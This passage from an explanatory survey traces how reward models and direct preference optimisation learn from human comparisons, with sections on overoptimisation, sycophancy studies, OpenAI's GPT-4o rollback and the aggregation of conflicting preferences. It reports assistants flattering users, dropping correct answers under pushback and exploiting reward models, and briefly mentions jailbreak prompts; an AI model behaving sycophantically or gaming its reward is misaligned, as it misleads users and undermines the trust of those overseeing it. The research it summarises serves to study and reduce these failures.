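Instead of stopping, a designer can collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If α and β stay the same and the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

β d log k

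At the peak for a single reward model, the score is βd. Covering the same distance in four stages would add 1.39βd, more than doubling the score. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which relies on simplifying assumptions and cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages. It fits earlier results with robots and Atari games, where learning worked much better when people kept judging throughout. However, fresh labels do not remove the loss from noise, because that loss is part of α.

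Another reply is to train several reward models and distrust answers that they score differently. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that such ensembles can reduce overoptimisation. The method works only if the models make different mistakes. If they were all trained on ratings from people who favour long answers, they will all give padded answers high scores, and their agreement will make those scores look more reliable than they are.

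A designer might also correct for a known fault, such as the tendency of Stiennon and colleagues' reward model to undervalue improvements that made a summary shorter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The correction changed how often the trained model's answers beat human ones at each KL divergence, but it did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

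All these replies depend on knowing when a reward model has gone wrong. Researchers usually test one on comparisons it has not seen. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Gao and colleagues found what they called weak evidence that reward models with equal losses on such tests also withstand optimisation equally well.

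### Agreeing with the user

A reward model can also predict raters' choices perfectly and still reward the wrong thing, if those choices are mistaken. The best-studied example is *sycophancy*, which means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that it was common in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

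To see whether human judgements encourage this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. The language model GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a weight α to each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

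Here σ is the logistic function, and each φ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer has more of the feature. This is close to the weighted-feature rewards of early IRL, and the Laplacian prior on the weights has the same effect as Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards. The model predicted 71.3 per cent of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Its weights can therefore give a fair idea of what such a reward model learns from these comparisons.

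Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but reinforcement learning can magnify even a small advantage in the comparisons, as it would with the two wedding-dress summaries.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated different replies to a user who believed each one. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions, the agreeing reply scored higher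 45 per cent of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts using a related reward model.

Optimising for reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model made two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured less common, but biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In a tougher test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and let the reward model choose. About 75 per cent of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent when a perfect judge of truth chose. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored reduced sycophancy, so the reward model could already detect some sycophancy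 that it did not otherwise penalise.

### What better raters can fix

Sharma and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between replies that agreed with a misconception and replies that corrected it and explained why. Five people judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Flattery cannot explain their errors, because they did not hold the false beliefs themselves. They had no internet access and sometimes could not tell which of two convincing arguments was right.

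Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters carefully, and the raters came to agree closely with the researchers. Such training works when the researchers can recognise the better answer and teach others to do so, but it does not help with questions that neither group can answer. Sharma and colleagues proposed pooling more judgements or giving raters assistance, though pooling will help only where most raters are right.

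When people train a model by comparing answers instead of demonstrating a task, their mistakes are errors of judgement rather than errors of action. A rater may want the true answer but choose a false one by mistake, and the reward model cannot distinguish the rater's preference from the mistake.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

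OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a made-up example, the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from users' ratings scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings signal 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.4. Changing only the weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, makes the flattering answer win by 0.2.

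OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

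The post *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who had worked on the summarisation project and InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI, and who thought it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. These ratings come from people using the product for their own purposes, so they are closer than contractors' comparisons to the hope of learning from ordinary conduct. But the person rating the answer is also the one being flattered, and rates it before finding out whether the advice was any good.

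OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The episode is strong evidence that a company can optimise for what users approve of and produce a model it has to withdraw, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal was the main cause.

### Whether raters are the source

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, questioned the view that human preferences are mainly responsible for sycophancy. They studied three openly documented models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinions, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers after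 fine-tuning on example answers and then after training on comparisons:

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Training on comparisons increased sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of it was already there.

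Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing, checked that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In all three models, the four datasets that activated it most strongly consisted of example answers, not comparisons. They noted that strong activation suggests but does not prove that a dataset caused the behaviour.

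These results do not rule out reward models as a cause. All three models learned from comparisons by methods that do not use a separate reward model, so the study did not test what happens when reinforcement learning trains a model to score well on one. Example answers can also come from existing models, as OpenAI mentions in describing its own training, and those models may have learned from human preferences. Sharma and colleagues had already found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. They argued that reinforcement learning would have removed it if the reward model had strongly penalised it, but the sycophancy remained.

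*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also narrows the criticism of raters. In three sets of comparisons, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Someone who says something true should usually be told so. A reward model that learns from such choices needs to recognise when agreement is deserved, and a general penalty on agreement would wrongly teach it to mark down deserved agreement too.

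### Pooling people who disagree

Even raters who make no mistakes may want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagined a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of users get a benefit of 1 from an answer that leaves out the grants, the other 20 per cent get a benefit of 10 from an answer that includes them, and neither group benefits from the other answer. Including the grants gives an average benefit of 2, compared with 0.8 for leaving them out. But four in five comparisons favour leaving them out, so the reward model will score that answer higher.

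A rater's income affects the choice here, but the reward model does not receive it. Siththaranjan and colleagues called such information *hidden context*, which can also include a rater's mood or which of two sets of instructions the rater was following. They proved that when every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the usual training method ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer wins against the alternatives. The eighteenth-century voting rule of that name gives the same ranking.

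This differs from counting majorities, and it can go wrong even when the majority favours the most beneficial answer in every comparison. Suppose people with back pain ask for advice, and three possible answers help them by the following invented amounts:

| Answer | Benefit to 60% of people | Benefit to 40% of people | Average benefit | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise plan | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
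| General advice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 70% |
| Reassurance | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

The exercise plan has the highest average benefit and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But general advice has the highest Borda count because it always beats reassurance. Fitting the logistic formula to these comparisons gives scores of 0 for the exercise plan, 0.31 for general advice and −1.24 for reassurance. The reward model would predict that 58 per cent of people prefer general advice to the exercise plan, although 60 per cent prefer the plan. Without reassurance in the comparisons, the plan would have scored highest.

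Raters may also gain by lying. If the 60 per cent who benefit from the exercise plan claim to like general advice least, the general advice's share of wins falls to 40 per cent and the plan comes first.

The pooled score is not any one person's reward, and it may not be the average of people's rewards either. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when comparisons depend on hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit, however many comparisons it has. A 60–40 split, for example, could come from a group of nearly indifferent people or from two groups with strong and opposite wishes. But if the hidden influences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, the pooled ranking usually matches the ranking by average benefit.

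### A distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each answer. If a rater prefers answer a to answer b, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. If people consistently agree about an answer, the network can fit their choices with a small variance. If they split over it, a larger variance fits better. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores.

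This distribution is meant to preserve disagreement between people no matter how much data there is, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's posterior can narrow as more data arrives.

They tested the method on Anthropic's public comparisons. In half of these, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one, but the reward model did not know which rule applied. The researchers also collected pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one, and how often it correctly picked the more helpful answer to ordinary questions:

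| Reward model | Scores harmful reply higher | Picks more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, combined data | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, used cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, used cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

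Cautious use means judging an answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of its mean. A reply that is very helpful by one rule and very harmful by the other has a wide distribution, so its 1st percentile is low. Both versions did worse than the ordinary model when the researchers used only the mean, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring rather than from learning a distribution by itself.

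The distributions also showed that the data mixed two aims. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in scores the text of the answers could explain. Using means and variances, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A designer could treat such a drop as a warning of mixed aims without knowing which raters had followed which instructions.

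The table does not show how well the method withstands optimisation, because no assistant was trained on the cautious scores. Caution also has a drawback when people's needs differ. In the back-pain example, the exercise plan is useless to 40 per cent of people, so its low end is 0, while general advice is worth 2 to everyone. A cautious policy would give general advice and lose most of the average benefit. It could do better by asking the person a question first, but a reward model that scores one finished answer at a time gives it no direct way to learn when asking is worthwhile.

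## Direct preference optimisation and the return of inverse reinforcement learning, 2023 to 2026

InstructGPT needed one network to score answers and another to write them, and the writing network had to keep generating new answers throughout reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can be trained directly on people's comparisons of answers. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, but aims at the same best policy as RLHF.

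### Solving for the reward

RLHF looks for the policy π whose answers earn the highest score r(x, y), minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model π_ref. Ziegler and colleagues had already noted the form of the best policy. With its normalising constant, it is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π\* into the objective shows why this policy is the best, because the objective for any policy π then becomes

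β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is highest at π = π\*.

Earlier projects could not calculate Z(x), so they approximated π\* with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

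The comparison formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so the unknown term β log Z(x) cancels. If y_w is the answer a person preferred and y_l the other one, then

P(y_w preferred) = σ( β log( π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

DPO substitutes the language model for π\* and trains it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is −log P, as it is when training a reward model.

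Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½), or 0.14, so the predicted chance that a person will pick the first answer is 53 per cent. To reach a gap of 1, where the predicted chance is 73 per cent, training must multiply the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by about 22,000. If each answer has 50 tokens, training need only raise the probability of each token in the first by a tenth and lower that of each token in the second by a tenth.

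Each comparison pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the other's down. The push is proportional to the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice, so it is weak for pairs the model already ranks correctly with confidence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

Comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant, and the method works because that constant does not affect the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, among rewards that differ only in these constants, one can be written as β log(π/π_ref), the one for which Z(x) is 1. Suppose β is 1 and there are only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, to which the reference model assigns equal probability. DPO represents the same preference with rewards of 0.38 and −0.62, which also differ by 1.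 Ng and Russell had struggled to choose among rewards that fit the same behaviour, but DPO can use the most convenient reward because those that differ only in these constants all give the same best policy.

### The first results

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, models continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, at every KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward.

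On Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36 and 26 per cent. People who compared the two policies' Reddit summaries chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47 per cent of the time, or 54 per cent when it was also asked which summary was more concise.

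These results show that DPO could compete with one implementation of PPO on fairly small models. They don't show that DPO was better in general. Sun and van der Schaar cite later studies in which carefully tuned PPO outperformed DPO, though they describe DPO as more stable and easier to tune.

### What became of the reward

After DPO, anyone with the trained model and the reference model can calculate an implicit reward for any answer, β log(π/π_ref), and test it on new comparisons. But this reward cannot serve as an independent check on the policy, because it measures how much training has raised an answer's probability. Researchers who use RLHF can examine a reward model before using it to train a policy, as Stiennon and colleagues did by testing theirs on summaries in which people's roles had been swapped. DPO does not allow this separate check, because training changes the reward and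 the policy together.

DPO's implicit reward closely resembles τ log π, the reward in Cao and colleagues' analysis that merely restates an agent's behaviour, but it describes how training changed the model's behaviour. It provides information about people only because their comparisons drove that change.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended the argument from whole answers to single tokens. They treated the text so far as the state s and the next token as the action a. If s′ is the text with that token added, the implicit reward for the token is

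β log( π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the total reward the best policy can expect from a partial text onward, less the KL penalty. The terms in V are potential shaping, so over a complete answer they sum to −V(s₀), which is the same for every answer to the prompt. The total score therefore preserves the differences in reward between answers, which are what people's comparisons can reveal, while a single token's score also includes the change in V from adding that token.

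These token scores can help locate mistakes. Suppose an answer receives its whole reward at the end, and an error in the middle makes a good result unlikely. The value falls when the wrong token appears, so that token gets a low score even though r is zero there. Rafailov and colleagues showed this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The trained model gave low scores to the altered words and similar scores to the rest, although it had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. The researchers presented this as a promising example and did not measure how reliably it happens.

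They also proved that every language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward, given the KL penalty or a similar bonus for randomness. This holds even for a model that writes nonsense, so finding a reward that a language model maximises is not evidence that anyone wants what it writes. The result resembles one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations of a person, in which she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does.

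The same work explains why DPO often makes even the preferred answers less probable. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. Halving the preferred answer's probability and cutting the other's to an eighth gives the same gap as doubling the preferred answer's and halving the other's. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own answers, must be negative once the policy has changed. When developers first train the reference model on the preferred answers, as they often do, the probability of those answers tends to fall. The lost probability goes to answers that people may never have compared.

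Searching for answers to which a DPO model assigns high probability is equivalent to searching for answers with a high implicit reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the model's win rate against the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4, by 10 to 15 per cent. Keeping more than five produced much longer summaries and a lower win rate, which Rafailov and colleagues took as a sign of overoptimisation.

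### Learning from written demonstrations

DPO still requires comparisons, but most of the text a language model learns from is closer to a demonstration. Sun and van der Schaar propose treating writing as a Markov decision process without a reward. On this view, a model that learns to predict the next token is copying what the writers of its training text did in each state. Pretraining on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning on good answers are therefore both imitation, of the kind that Abbeel and Ng had contrasted with learning a reward.

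On long tasks, the mistakes of a learner that copies an expert can compound, because it trained only on situations the expert reached and one mistake can lead it to unfamiliar ones. In 2011, Stéphane Ross and colleagues showed that the number of mistakes can grow with εT², where ε is the error rate on the expert's own states and T is the number of steps. If the expert also supplies the right action in the states the learner reaches, the number grows only with εT. For a text of 100 tokens, with each token counted as a step and an error rate of one in a thousand, εT² is 10 and εT is 0.1.

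Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IRL to written demonstrations. They adapted a method by Garg and colleagues so that, for each token in a demonstration, the program minimises

−log π(a|s) + λ( log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′) )²

The first term is ordinary imitation. The expression in brackets is the reward that Cao and colleagues derived from a policy and its value function v, with τ = 1. The second term therefore penalises large implied rewards, much as Ng and Russell's method did in 2000, and links the choice of each token to its effect on later ones. Setting λ to zero gives supervised fine-tuning.

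The researchers used models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a version of Google's PaLM 2. IRL brought small gains on summaries, translation and school mathematics, and a clearer gain in the variety of the answers. When the model also learned from its own text, the answers became even more varied but hardly improved in quality. In most control tasks, a learner can see its mistakes and practise recovering from them, but a language model has less to gain from such practice because it can only add to what it has written.

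Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the learned reward tracked the quality of answers. They had no true reward to compare it with, so they measured the correlation between the ranking of answers by learned reward and their ranking by standard automatic measures, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For this test, the model also learned from some of its own text.

| Task | Automatic measure | IRL reward | Reward implied by ordinary imitation |
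|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| English to German translation | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics | Correct answers, with calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Text demonstrations thus contain some information about quality that ordinary imitation does not turn into a usable score. But the first row is less impressive than it looks, because ROUGE is a poor guide to which summaries people prefer. The figure for mathematics may be low because the test scores only the final number, which is a small part of what the model writes.

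### Inferring what a trained model pursues

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. They then treated each model as the expert and tried to infer its reward from its output. As in Ng and Russell's loss, the penalty for a pair that the inferred reward puts in the wrong order is larger than the credit for a pair in the right order.

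The inferred rewards told toxic sentences from harmless ones with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85 per cent. Joselowitz and colleagues then trained the original models again, using the inferred rewards. The table shows the probability of toxic text on a standard set of prompts:

| Model | Before training | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the inferred reward |
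|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The inferred reward worked about as well as the original for the smaller model. The larger model is a weak test because even the true reward barely changed its behaviour. When the expert was a badly trained version of the smaller model, training on the inferred reward raised the probability to 16.51 per cent.

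The method may not have recovered the original reward. The researchers had already sorted its training pairs into toxic and non-toxic text, which specified the quality it had to find. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance what to sort for. The inferred rewards also classified sentences slightly more accurately than the true reward did, which is useful for detecting toxicity but unexpected if they were reconstructions of that reward.

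The old ambiguity appeared too. In one run on the smaller model, eight versions of the inferred reward classified text about equally well but gave very different scores. Some mainly punished toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues called this a strength, because the different rewards could reflect the variety of human preferences. That interpretation is doubtful, since the expert had been trained using a single automatic classifier. The rewards differed because the expert's behaviour did not determine a single reward. In *The Alignment Auditor*, two members of the team, Bou and Patel, later treated such differences as uncertainty.

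### Why a separate reward model can still help

If DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF, training a separate reward model seems unnecessary. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods give the same policy when optimisation is exact and the reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards. A reward model may lose information from the comparisons it was trained on but cannot add any, and the answers a policy generates afterwards contain no new human judgements.

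In practice, training a separate reward model helped. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the policy and the reward model from the same network and training both on the same comparisons. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO again on the best and worst. GPT-4o rated the resulting summaries above those from DPO on the original comparisons alone. The extra round also improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO on the same comparisons.

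They tested several explanations for the difference. Both procedures used the same optimiser and the same kind of penalty for moving away from the reference model, so neither could explain it. Nearly tripling the number of posts in the extra round hardly improved the results, which counts against the idea that more machine-labelled examples make the search easier. The advantage also remained when all the original comparisons came from a single model, so it did not depend on giving the reward model unusually varied data.

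Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer can be simpler than writing one. For example, a program can learn a reward for a maze just by seeing that paths reaching the exit without crossing a wall beat all others. To learn a policy directly, it needs examples that settle the best direction in every cell. RLHF first finds a fairly simple reward and then considers only policies that are good for it, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

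Two findings support this. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. A separate reward model predicted unseen comparisons better than a reward calculated from token probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares how training on one answer changes the scores of others under the two kinds of model. In its equations for implicit rewards, the change depends partly on whether the answers use the same tokens, so a paraphrase might score quite differently from the original.

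The argument revives a reason Ng and Russell gave for IRL, that a reward may describe a task much more simply than a policy does. But Ng and Russell assumed there were fewer possible rewards than policies. A reward network and a policy network of the same size can express equally many functions, so Swamy and colleagues also have to assume that large networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. They claimed only that they had found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The experiments are good evidence that a separate reward model can help, at least for summaries, but weaker evidence about why it helps.

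### Where rewards come from now

A reward model can learn from a language model's judgements instead of people's. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method for training an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. People write a short list of principles, and a language model judges answers by them. The aims were to let AI systems help supervise other AI systems, make the assistant explain its objections instead of evading questions, and make the rules more transparent. Developers can change the objective by editing the list, without collecting new labels.

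A language model that can judge an answer against a criterion written in English removes part of the obstacle that Abbeel and Ng illustrated with "personal happiness". People again write down the objective, but in words whose meaning the model has learned from human text. The model has to infer what those words mean instead of inferring what people want from how they behave.

A rubric works the same way but is more specific. It lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, and a person or a model checks each item. If a user asks about chest pain, for example, a rubric might give points for recommending urgent care and deduct them for naming a drug dose without a warning. Whoever writes the rubric decides how many points each item is worth, as engineers once set the weights for lane changes and collisions by hand.

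For mathematics and some programming tasks, developers can do without the judge. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward if it is correct. Sun and van der Schaar cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, as a prominent example. Training on right-or-wrong signals greatly improved the model's reasoning, and it began to write out long workings in which it often reconsidered earlier steps.

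Such a check is close to the ordinary reinforcement learning that IRL started from, where a designer writes the reward. It avoids raters' preference for flattery or length, but it covers only what a program can check. Sun and van der Schaar also cite studies in which spurious or minimal rewards improved performance considerably, apparently because training taught the models a useful format for their answers. A higher score after such training is therefore weak evidence that the reward itself taught the model to reason.

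| Source of the reward | What people supply | What the system has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Choices between answers | Which answers people will prefer |
| AI judgements against principles | General rules in words | How the rules apply to an answer |
| Rubrics | Specific criteria and their weights | Whether an answer meets them |
| Automatic checks | A correct answer or a test | Nothing about people's wishes |

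Developers can combine several reward signals, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Somebody has to decide how much weight each signal gets, so part of the reward is set by hand even in a system that learns partly from people's choices.

### Whether RLHF is inverse reinforcement learning

Sun and van der Schaar write that both RLHF and DPO "can be viewed as IRL methods", because they infer preferences or underlying objectives from human feedback. The mathematics supports this view. RLHF assumes that a hidden reward drives people's choices, and fits a reward model to those choices with the same exponential rule that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that earns a high reward from that model. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO as a form of inverse Q-learning, a branch of IRL that works with action values. IRL results about ambiguity also apply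 to DPO, because potential shaping reappears in its token scores.

Wulfmeier and colleagues describe RLHF as related to IRL but different "in key aspects", chiefly because IRL learns from demonstrations and the agent's own behaviour, while RLHF learns from paired preferences. The difference matters because an observer of a demonstration has to guess the alternatives, whereas a paired preference includes both options. A method that works for one kind of data may be useless for the other.

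The term "inverse reinforcement learning" is also used much more broadly than it once was. Sun and van der Schaar apply it to Prompt-OIRL, which learns from records of which instructions led a language model to correct answers, then chooses the instruction most likely to work for a new question. Prompt-OIRL learns a reward from past data, but those data record whether answers were correct rather than what people wanted.

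RLHF counts as inverse reinforcement learning if the term is defined by the form of the calculation. Russell's original question was narrower, since he wanted to find the reward that the observed agent was itself pursuing. InstructGPT's reward model does not meet that standard, because it was never meant to describe the contractors' own motives. The toxicity rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues inferred fit it better, although the agent they describe is a language model.
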